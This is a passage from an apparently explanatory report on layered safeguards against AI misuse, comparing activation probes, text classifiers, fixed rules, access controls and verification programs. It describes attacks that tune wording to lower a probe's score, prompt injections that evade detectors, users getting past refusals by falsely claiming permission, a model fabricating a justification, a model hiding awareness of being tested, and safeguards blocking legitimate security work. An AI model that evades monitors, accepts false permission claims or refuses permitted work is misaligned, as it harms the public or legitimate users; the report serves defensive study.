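| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 9% | 21% |
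| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text | 11% | 55% | 0.2% | 11% | 42% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged over every token. If 200 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,800 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but a million tokens can dilute its score too.

Using the single highest score prevents dilution, but a long harmless prompt is likely to contain something that scores high. One probe that did this missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the sliding-window probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest average.

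Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, reducing the share of long attacks it missed to about 1%, but training cost 22 times as much. Long prompts were also a problem for the smaller text-reading model, which missed more than half of the long attacks.

The table also suggests that a probe and a text classifier could each catch attacks the other misses. The sliding-window probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed twice as many of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. When the probe was used for the clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8%, the pair had a lower overall error rate than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. However, the uncertainty ranges were wide, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't greatly reduce the success of adaptive attackers. Google used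 the findings to put probes into its public Gemini services.

### A probe for agents that could help with cyberattacks

Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Beam, Reflection AI's model, to monitor long sessions in which an agent writes code and runs tools. The probe carries a small memory from token to token, unlike a plain linear probe, so its score can reflect something the user wrote much earlier. They trained it on more than a million passages that a language model had labeled harmful or harmless.

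They compared it with several general-purpose models that read the text, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. They set both detectors in the table to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

| | Probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
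| Harmless sessions flagged in a separate set of ordinary coding work | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better at finding the harmful passages within a session, but only slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any. It would therefore help a developer who wants to stop one dangerous command and let the rest of the work continue, but would add little for one who plans to review or end the whole session.

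The comparison doesn't isolate the value of reading activations. The probe was trained on a million labels from the same process that labeled the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. A text classifier trained on those labels might close much of the gap. On a separate test of single requests, all three text-reading models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks from Gray Swan's automated attacker. The attacks had succeeded 8.27% of the time against Beam without the probe, but only 0.56% both succeeded and went unflagged by the probe. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful aims. The attacker had never received feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't show how well the probe would withstand someone trying to evade it.

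### Why a similar probe stopped nothing in the seven-layer test

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the middle probe detected most of the plainly worded harmful requests, but on Vicuna it blocked none of the requests that an attacker had adapted to it. That probe differed from Anthropic's in several ways.

| | Probe in Anthropic's comparison | Middle probe on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Synthetic exchanges, including jailbreaks | A pool of harmful and harmless prompts |
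| Text covered | The request, then the answer as the model writes it | The request only |
| Layers read | All | One |
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Vicuna-7B, which rarely refuses |
| Attacker | People, in recorded attempts not adapted to the probe | An automated search that tested each version against the probe |

The most important difference is probably the attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the search tried hundreds of versions per aim and could return only a request that the probe allowed. Its requests scored 66 points lower, on average, than the same aims typed plainly. People also adapted their attempts against Anthropic's production system, but they had no comparable way to test hundreds of versions of each request directly against the probe.

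It may have mattered too that the search only had to make the request look harmless before Vicuna began to write. A probe that also read the answer would have had another chance to detect the attack once the model started giving harmful instructions. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe on the answers of seven open models, using 40 fixed attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. Stopping the answer when the probe fired reduced the attacks' success rate to zero on every model. Those attacks didn't adapt to the probe, however, so this probe might also have failed against a search like Alotaibi and Ahmed's.

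The protected model affects how much freedom the attacker has. Vicuna complied so readily that the search could focus on evading the probe. On Llama-2, the search also had to overcome refusals. It found no request that would pass the probe for 48 of the 100 aims, though only one of those 48 had succeeded without the probe.

Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. A useful test would be to run the same kind of search against a probe that reads every layer and the answer.

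### Reading the model that the attacker is steering

Unlike a text classifier, which has its own network, a probe takes its input from the activations of the model that the attacker is trying to influence. Wording that changes how the model responds therefore also changes the probe's input. Anthropic argues that this makes a probe harder to fool, because a model's internal representations are harder to manipulate than its final output. A model can't give detailed help with a request without some information about that request in its activations.

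Reading the model's internals helps particularly when a request is written in cipher, because the protected model must decode it to answer. Kramár and colleagues cite work by Youstra and others that found probes better than language-model classifiers at catching such requests. Ball and colleagues' proof about fast input filters doesn't cover filters that read the model's internals.

However, an attacker doesn't have to remove the harmful information from the activations. If new wording changes them from *h* to *h* + *δ*, a linear probe's score becomes

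*w*·(*h* + *δ*) + *b* = *z* + *w·δ*

The attacker needs *w·δ* to be negative enough to bring the score below the threshold. The weights *w* define only one direction among thousands, so the activations can move a long way along that direction and still contain the information the model uses to answer.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested this with prompt injections. The researchers used full access to a small Qwen model to find text they could add to lower a probe's score while the model still followed the injected instructions. Each detector had a false positive rate of 5%.

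| Detector | Attacks caught before the added text | Attacks caught after it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60% |

Without the added text, the probe caught every attack, so the text classifier would have contributed nothing. When the text was added, the probe alone missed 52.5% of attacks, while the two together would miss at most 40%. A developer who measured the pair only on ordinary attacks would have discarded the text classifier and lost its protection against attacks that target the probe. The researchers didn't try to evade both detectors at once, which would be a harder test of the pair.

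A probe can also keep working when refusal training fails. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* compared the direction its probe used with the direction that changes a model's answers from compliance to refusal, and found that the probe relied on different information. A jailbreak could therefore suppress a refusal and still leave the probe's score high, though an attacker who knew about the probe would have a reason to lower its score too.

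### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. Anthropic has also built tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model together, one to describe an activation in writing and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. The second copy can reconstruct the activation accurately only if the description preserves information about it.

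These descriptions could reveal a problem that nobody had trained a probe to detect. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped uncover cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Writing them also requires running another copy of the model, which takes far more computation than a linear probe.

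Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but that the interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. One reason for developing them is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to read.

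Lindsey is mainly concerned with misbehavior by the model itself, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Hidden reasoning is less of an obstacle to detecting misuse by a person who wants written instructions, because the answer must still contain the harmful help in a form the person can use.

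## What do fixed rules and access controls add to learned classifiers?

Text classifiers and activation probes learn from examples to estimate how harmful an exchange is, and an attacker can search for wording that lowers the estimate. Some fixed rules and access controls don't depend on wording. If an agent has no permission to use a tool, rephrasing the request won't give it permission. Such limits can stop requests that a classifier misses, as long as nothing the user types can change them.

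### Rules about content and rules about action

A content rule tests text or files. Blocklists look for particular words, pattern matches look for known phrases with some variation, and hash matching compares a file with known material. Other rules, such as the likelihood filter that stopped machine-generated suffixes but missed fluent attacks, measure how statistically unusual the text is.

Content rules fail when people reword the content. Adding an attacker's new description of a chemical to a blocklist catches only that wording. Hash matching can't recognize material that nobody has catalogued. An ordinary cryptographic hash also changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, though hashes designed for images tolerate small edits.

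According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), rules are fast and precise on known attack wording, while classifiers cope better with paraphrases but wrongly flag more legitimate questions about attacks. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026), a set of 75 hand-written patterns for detecting prompt injection had a precision (the share of flags that were right) of 99.2% but caught only 14.1% of attacks. A small learned classifier that scores short runs of characters caught 96.0%, and its reported F1 implies a precision of about 88%. Precision depends on how many attacks a test contains, so the two precision figures are only roughly comparable.

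An action rule checks what the system is about to do, such as which tool it will call or which file it will open. If an agent can read only one project folder and has no network access, an attempt to upload a customer list would fail regardless of the reason the user gave.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes a check that compares each tool call with a table of what the current session may do, and uses a cryptographic signature to detect tampering. The check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. Together with several other defenses, it reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% on a benchmark of 847 scenarios. That result doesn't isolate the table's contribution.

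An action rule is independent of wording only if it controls the tool or file itself. A rule that searches a command for dangerous text is still a content rule, because there are many ways to write the same command. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's commands before they run, partly by working out which files each one would read or write. Removing that step lowered its F1 score from 85% to 68%.

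Rules can also have gaps, as Yang's did in subjects they weren't written for. An allowlist, which permits only listed actions, avoids this problem by blocking everything its author didn't think of, including legitimate tasks.

Action rules can't prevent harm done with permitted tools, so an agent that can send emails can send fraudulent ones. A chatbot that only writes text has no actions to restrict, so a developer who wants to stop it from explaining how to make a weapon still needs refusal training and classifiers.

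### Where to put the rule

The same rule and classifier can give very different protection depending on which one can overrule the other. Yang reports miss rates for the fixed rules, one language-model judge, and both together, which are enough to calculate the results of different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 13.4% |
| Judge alone | 10.5% |
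| Both check everything, and either can block | 1.3% |
| The judge checks only what the rules flag, and can clear it | 22.6% |

In the last arrangement, a harmful action gets through if either the rules or the judge misses it, which happens in 13.4 + 10.5 − 1.3 = 22.6% of cases. Developers may choose this arrangement to save money, since most traffic never reaches the judge. *RIPA* (2026) tested a similar design for robots controlled by language models, and the keyword rule had missed every successful attack, so none reached the judge. It is safer to have the rule block clear matches and send everything else to the classifier, although this saves little computation if matches are rare.

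A rule can also come after the classifier as a hard limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for self-improving agents in which a fixed rule's rejection always overrides a model's approval. This gives the protection in the table's third row, but a legitimate action that the rule rejects stays blocked even if the model approves it. Rules therefore work best as hard limits when they are almost never wrong.

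The third option is to use a rule to select cases for a stricter check. In the *CARE* tests, fixed rules alone had an F1 score of 85.0%. Sending selected cases to a language-model judge raised the score only to 85.6% but halved the share of harmless commands flagged, so the judge was useful mainly for clearing false positives.

When a pattern match triggers a stricter check, that check has to be able to change the outcome. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examines SafeHarness, a defense that consults a language model only when a pattern matches. The system flags every match whatever the model concludes, so the model can't correct a false positive. It does rewrite the text before the agent reads it, which may still help.

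*Parallax* (2026) describes a stage in which 37 rules and a learned classifier both check an agent's actions, and either can block them. The classifier was 98.8% accurate on its own test data, but it wrongly flags some harmless file-writing and email actions. Operators can exempt these action types from the classifier, but then only the rules check them at this stage, which gives an attacker a reason to use them.

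### Checking who is asking

OpenAI argues that access should depend on who is using the tool, because the same cybersecurity request can be legitimate or criminal (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*).

Approving some users changes the classifier's task for everyone. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 requests for help with software exploits, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and blocks 2% of the legitimate ones. The developer then approves a group of professionals who send 90,000 of the requests, and turns the classifier off for them.

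| | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No approved users | 1,980 | 50 |
| Approved users send 10 of the malicious requests | 180 | 60 |
| Approved users send 200 of the malicious requests | 184 | 240 |

If the approval process works well, it prevents about nine in ten wrongful blocks and lets through only about 10 more malicious requests. It also raises the malicious share of the remaining public traffic from 1% to about 10%. As a result, 84% of flagged public requests are malicious instead of 32%, so the developer can set a stricter threshold for the public. If the process works badly, nearly five times as many malicious requests get through as before.

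Access controls can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of an attacker's attempts, and the developer suspends an account after five flags. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds before the suspension is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). With 20 accounts, the chance rises to about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Suspension therefore works much better if new accounts are hard to get, which is one reason to check identities.

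Automatically suspending accounts based on their number of flags would also affect honest users. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 500 harmless requests gets five flags on average. A developer could count only serious flags or have a person review the flags before suspending an account.

A rate limit slows an attacker without banning anyone. Alotaibi and Ahmed's recombining attacker typically tried 720 versions for each aim, which would take about two weeks at 50 requests a day.

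### When a claim of permission is enough

An access control adds little if a person can pass it by typing that they have permission. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found many cases of this. Talos collected prompt logs and other files that people had left behind while using AI for crime or security testing. Often they only had to claim that they owned the target, or that the work was for a contest or a bug bounty (a program that pays people to report flaws). Few used sophisticated disguises.

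In one case, a person was using a model to build a bulk email system. When the model objected that the recipients hadn't signed up and that the messages resembled phishing, the person replied that the addresses belonged to former users of their own site. The model accepted this without evidence and made up an explanation for dataset names that contradicted the claim. Another person saved a note in the assistant's memory saying that all targets were "pre-approved", so that the claim would carry over to every later session.

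Some models asked for proof, such as a link to the bug bounty program or a written scope for the test, though not consistently. In one person's logs, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization, but in other conversations it carried out attacks after short claims such as "it's my own site".

Talos's analysis is good evidence that unsupported claims of permission can work, but it gives no success rates. Talos could study only people careless enough to leave logs behind, and it couldn't always tell whether they really had permission.

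In these cases, the model itself judged from the conversation whether the user had permission. A false claim that convinces the model also removes its reason to refuse, so the check and the refusal fail together, and the conditional bypass rate is close to 100%. A limit that the model can be persuaded to lift is therefore part of its refusal training, not a separate layer.

A setting that the attacker controls has a similar weakness. One of the people Talos studied had a permission file that approved 121 command patterns in advance, so the agent could work with few interruptions. Such a file can protect a user from an agent's mistakes, but it can't stop the user from harming other people with the agent, because the user decides what the file allows.

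According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, relaxed safeguards are off by default even after OpenAI approves a business. An administrator has to turn them on for particular users or projects, and a claim in a prompt doesn't change the setting.

### The verification programs

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some cybersecurity safeguards for people they have verified. The table summarizes the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's published terms for its program, Daybreak.

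| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, multi-factor sign-in |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users, background checks, company-controlled devices |
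| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users, review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval, single sign-on |

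Approval for cyber work doesn't remove every safeguard. For example, Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks in all three tiers, and its program leaves the biology safeguards in place.

The companies have differed in how widely they grant access. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI was more restrictive with a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, releasing it first to a small number of approved customers because of fears about misuse, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

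### Stolen, resold and refused access

An approved account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical key, so a stolen password isn't enough. By default, it also accepts software requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. In its Defense tier, Anthropic limits software access keys to seven days and will stop allowing them on December 15, 2026. The seven-day limit reduces how long a stolen key works, but an automated attack can still do a lot of damage in a week.

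Resale is harder to prevent technically, because the buyer can send requests through the approved customer's own systems. OpenAI bans resale and any use by outside customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service an organization offers its customers, and doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse. Neither company's terms give figures for stolen or resold access, so it is hard to judge how well these measures work.

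Verifying a person doesn't show that they have permission to attack a particular target. One tester in the Talos analysis seemed to do some legitimate consulting, but also ran password attacks on a shared server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target. A verified account could be misused in the same way, so developers still need classifiers and log review for approved users. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* application form says that the extra checks won't prevent all misuse, but that they substantially reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards.

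These programs also exclude or delay legitimate users. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes how Claude found a security flaw in a product he worked on, but the safeguards stopped it partway through the fix. He objected to waiting for approval, showing an identity document and giving up control over data retention. He used an open-weight model instead, and pointed out that criminals can do the same.

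Some of his objections are weaker than others, since Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and lets organizations keep an existing data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. But his point about criminals has some support, because Talos found an attacker who switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. An access control covers only the provider's own models, so it protects the public to the extent that those models are more useful to an attacker than the alternatives.

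Anthropic says it may turn an organization away because it cannot confirm who the organization is or because the organization's main business is not defense. It also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These reasons concern an organization's circumstances as well as its conduct, so Anthropic may refuse some applicants who have done nothing wrong.

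Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee approval. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reports being refused after passing the check and says support staff had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same person immediately.

Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how a cloud model refused to analyze forensic data for the AI company Hugging Face during a breach in July 2026, which slowed the company's response. Even a two-day review would be too slow during a breach, so security teams have to get approval beforehand.

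## Do separately built safeguards share one definition of harm?

Separately built safeguards often share one definition of harm. A developer may train an input classifier, an output classifier and an activation probe using the same written policy on what counts as harmful. The three layers may make different mistakes in applying that policy, but they will all tend to allow whatever it leaves out.

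Designers can build several systems to the same specification (implementation diversity) or give the systems different things to check (specification diversity). Two guard models that both look for requests about weapons differ only in implementation. A guard model and a permission check also differ in specification, because the permission check doesn't judge whether a request is harmful.

### When the policy leaves something out

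Suppose a developer writes a policy that covers weapons, malware and fraud but not stalking, and uses it to train three classifiers. A user asks the chatbot to work out a woman's daily routine from her public posts. All three classifiers apply the policy correctly and allow the request.

A fourth layer checks whether each account behaves like its stated user. Real estate agents mostly want help with property listings, so dozens of questions about one woman's movements look unusual, and the layer refers the account to a human reviewer, even though nobody designed it to detect stalking. It might also refer an agent who spends an evening planning a vacation, and it would probably miss a stalker who had registered as a private investigator.

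Even a weak layer of this kind can help more than another good classifier. Suppose each of three classifiers misses 10% of the harmful requests that the policy covers, and their misses are independent. All three then miss 0.1% of those requests. If the policy omits 2% of all harmful requests, the share that passes all three classifiers is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%.

| Layer added to the three classifiers | Harmful requests that get through |
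|---|---|
| None | 2.10% |
| A fourth classifier, equally accurate, trained from the same policy | 2.01% |
| An account check that catches a quarter of the omitted kind and nothing else | 1.60% |

The developer's own tests may not reveal the problem. If the test requests also come from the policy, none of them will involve stalking, and the measured all-layer failure rate will be 0.1%.

### Precedents in software and nuclear safety

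The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) were all written from one specification, so their tendency to fail together is evidence only about diversity of implementation. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson add in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that the versions were extremely reliable individually.

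Those programmers made mistakes in implementing a specification. A mistake in the specification itself is worse, because every version that follows it correctly will behave wrongly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that complex systems often fail even when every component meets its requirements, and that the requirements may be faulty.

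Nuclear regulators therefore consider more than who wrote the software. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission a method for finding design weaknesses that could disable several protections at once. The kinds of diversity it covers include design, function and signal. Two shutdown systems differ in signal if one measures temperature and the other pressure, and in function if one inserts control rods and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons.

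A classifier that reads requests and one that reads answers use different signals, but they may still apply the same policy. The account check in the example differs in function. Littlewood and Miller's result on negative covariance is a reason to prefer such differences, since requests that are hard for one kind of layer may be easy for the other.

### Where AI safeguards share a specification

Safeguards can share a definition of harm most directly through a constitution used to generate their training data, as in Anthropic's classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available input classifier built the same way. Before generating any data, its developers fixed a constitution of 46 parts, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones. They divided it into 2,940 subcategories and had language models write examples for each. A harm outside those subcategories might never appear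 in the training data. The constitution includes a general category for other harms, but someone still has to think of which harms belong in it.

Developers also borrow lists of harms from each other. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *ConsisGuard* (2026) each describe a guard model that uses the S-Eval taxonomy. The YuFeng-XGuard team chose an existing list because it thought a new one could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies. That is sensible, but any gap in S-Eval may affect both guards. The ConsisGuard team acknowledges that its constitution may be incomplete.

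Labels are another source of overlap. Alibaba's Qwen team had several Qwen models vote on whether Qwen3Guard's training examples were harmful (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues trained a small classifier, GLiGuard, on WildGuard's data and had GPT-4.1 add labels for the type of harm (*GLiGuard*, 2026). GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters and reads the whole text at once, while WildGuard has 7 billion and generates its verdict as text. A developer who combined GLiGuard and WildGuard would have two very different mechanisms trained on the same examples.

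Shared benchmarks can hide a gap that several guards have in common. The HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard teams used the same seven English benchmarks for harmful requests, and the Qwen3Guard team also used all nine of GLiGuard's benchmarks. If these tests leave out a kind of harm, failing to detect it won't lower any guard's score.

Policies from many organizations can even omit the same thing. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. Of the 144 definitions they could classify, 104 describe what the model writes, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's situation. None covers a child telling a chatbot that someone is hurting them, although many of the lists include child abuse as prohibited content.

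Egal and Taskin then wrote five messages in the style of such disclosures and sent them to six chatbots. All six recognized the harm when a child reported a friend's abuse, but none responded adequately when a child mentioned an injury while asking for homework help. None of the 30 responses included the open follow-up question that child interviewers recommend. This is a small test of the chatbots' own behavior, so it doesn't prove that the missing category caused the poor responses. The case also concerns a child in danger, not someone seeking harmful help. But the case shows that collecting policies from 17 sources doesn't guarantee that one of them will fill a particular gap.

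### How guard models with different policies disagree

When policies differ, guards can disagree sharply about the same text. The Qwen team designed Qwen3Guard to allow for such differences by having it label text safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial text as harmful, while its loose mode treats it as harmless. The table gives F1 scores on three English benchmarks and on a set of Chinese prompts about political subjects.

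| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Chinese political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 53.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 19.8 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 17.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 72.3 |

Switching the same model from strict to loose mode raised its score by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and lowered it by 15.4 on Aegis. Scores on these benchmarks therefore depend partly on how well a guard detects harm and partly on how closely its policy matches the benchmark's. The Qwen team found larger policy differences in the tests of requests than in the tests of answers, and suggests that some benchmarks allow a borderline request because the model may answer it safely, while others require the guard to block it at the start.

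Two guards can disagree often even if one catches nothing that the other misses. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, so adding the loose version to the strict one would catch nothing more.

Llama Guard 3's low score on Chinese political prompts also probably reflects a narrower policy more than an inability to recognize the text. The Qwen team made this test, and Qwen3Guard's policy prohibits deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures. Llama Guard 3's closest categories are defamation and false claims about how elections work. A developer outside China who added Qwen3Guard because it detects weapons or fraud content well would also import its political rule, unless they ignored flags in that category.

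Guards can also have different policies and still miss the same requests. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard instructions for a kitchen robot. Each instruction attached a harmful reason to an ordinary task, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The guards flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated the aim bluntly. When the instruction only implied the aim, Llama Guard 3 flagged 6% and the other two flagged none, although people recognized the harm in 82% of a sample.

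According to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the violent crime category in the image-reading version of Llama Guard 3 covers violence toward animals as well as people, so an omission doesn't explain this result. Karne and Balaji suggest that a robot's guard may need to reason about what an action will do, which a new list of prohibited subjects wouldn't enable it to do.

### Classifiers that take the policy as an input

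Some guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a written policy from the developer along with the conversation, which seems to offer an easy way to get specification diversity. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model, and could even run one model twice with two policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a design that keeps the developer's rules in a trusted part of the input and the conversation in an untrusted part, which should make it harder for users to add their own rules.

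This works only if the guard follows the policy it receives. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and kept the others. A guard that followed the policy should then have called every conversation safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to follow supplied policies, called only 36% of them safe. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, called 64% safe, or 82% when it reasoned before answering.

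Reordering the same rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Giving such a guard two different policies may therefore produce much less diversity than the policy texts suggest. A guard that flags conversations no rule prohibits will cause false refusals, though it may sometimes catch a harm the policy's author forgot.

Complicated policies are harder still. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. These figures understate how useful a model could be as a layer that only has to allow or block requests, because it can get the verdict right without finding every broken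 rule.

Different models given the same written policy usually reach the same verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is complete agreement, for one pair of models on posts that moderators had acted on. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. Safeguards built on different models can therefore interpret an ambiguous policy differently, and their disagreements may show where its wording needs work.

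### Shared conditions of failure

Safeguards can share an assumption as well as a policy. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) looked for shared assumptions among seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail, then used the literature to argue which techniques each condition would threaten.

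Two of the seven techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback and a version that uses feedback from an AI instead. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger one on the combined result.

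| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training for good behavior generalizes dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
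| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical entries, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. These three are also among the easiest techniques to adopt, but because they overlap so much, a developer who combined them would gain less protection than one might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only the first condition, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though nobody yet knows whether they are compatible.

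Dung and Mai's analysis rests on argument, and they call it exploratory. Their table shows which techniques could fail under the same condition, but not how likely they are to do so, so it can't be used to calculate a failure correlation. Some entries are also doubtful. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the paper's text says it may be prone to both. Counting them would double the technique's failure conditions from two to four.

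These techniques aim to prevent harm by the AI system itself, so the results don't carry over to misuse safeguards, but the method could. A developer could check each layer of a stack against conditions that might make it fail, such as "the policy omits this harm", "the request is in an obscure language" and "the attacker has an approved account". Any condition that could make every layer fail would be a good place to start testing.

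### One policy or several?

Using several policies can block questions that a service is meant to answer. Llama Guard 3 has a category for specialized financial, medical and legal advice, and Qwen3Guard has no equivalent. Suppose a health information service uses both guards and blocks a question if either one flags it. If 500 of its 10,000 daily questions ask for medical advice, Llama Guard 3 could block all 500, even though the service exists to answer them. The operators could turn that category off, but they would first have to compare the two guards' category lists.

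When any layer can block, the stack in effect prohibits everything that any layer's policy prohibits. That combined policy may not be written down anywhere, so a user who appeals a refusal may get no clear explanation. After a harmful answer, staff may struggle to tell whether a layer made a mistake or correctly followed a policy that allowed it.

A single policy makes these questions easier. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a system can tolerate faults only if its requirements are clear enough for an error to be recognized. HaloGuard labels each flag with a policy category, so a developer can count mistakes by subject and find the part of the constitution that needs work. One policy also keeps the labels on training examples consistent and lets a developer apply a single correction to every layer. In the stalking example, the developer could add the missing subject once and retrain all three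 classifiers.

Most developers are probably better off with one policy on prohibited content and a few layers that check something else, such as permissions or account behavior. If the account check can only refer cases to a person, its different standard won't cause contradictory refusals. The developer can also ask people who didn't write the policy to collect test requests, which may reveal omissions before an attacker finds them.

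Adding an omitted category to the policy isn't always an improvement. Egal and Taskin don't propose a detector for the disclosures they studied, because children often say things like "my dad yelled at me" and a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary complaints. The classifiers they examined also block, filter or refuse when they flag something, which would silence the child who most needed an answer.

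## How should the verdicts of several detectors be combined?

Detectors will sometimes disagree about a request, so the system needs a fusion rule that turns their verdicts into one decision about whether to answer. At the same false positive rate, averaging the scores of detectors of similar quality usually catches more harmful requests than counting their votes. Blocking whenever any detector flags a request can be safer if one detector is weak or has a score that an attacker can lower.

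### Counting votes

The simplest rules count how many detectors flag a request. The system can block the request if any detector flags it, only if all of them do, or if at least *k* of *n* do.

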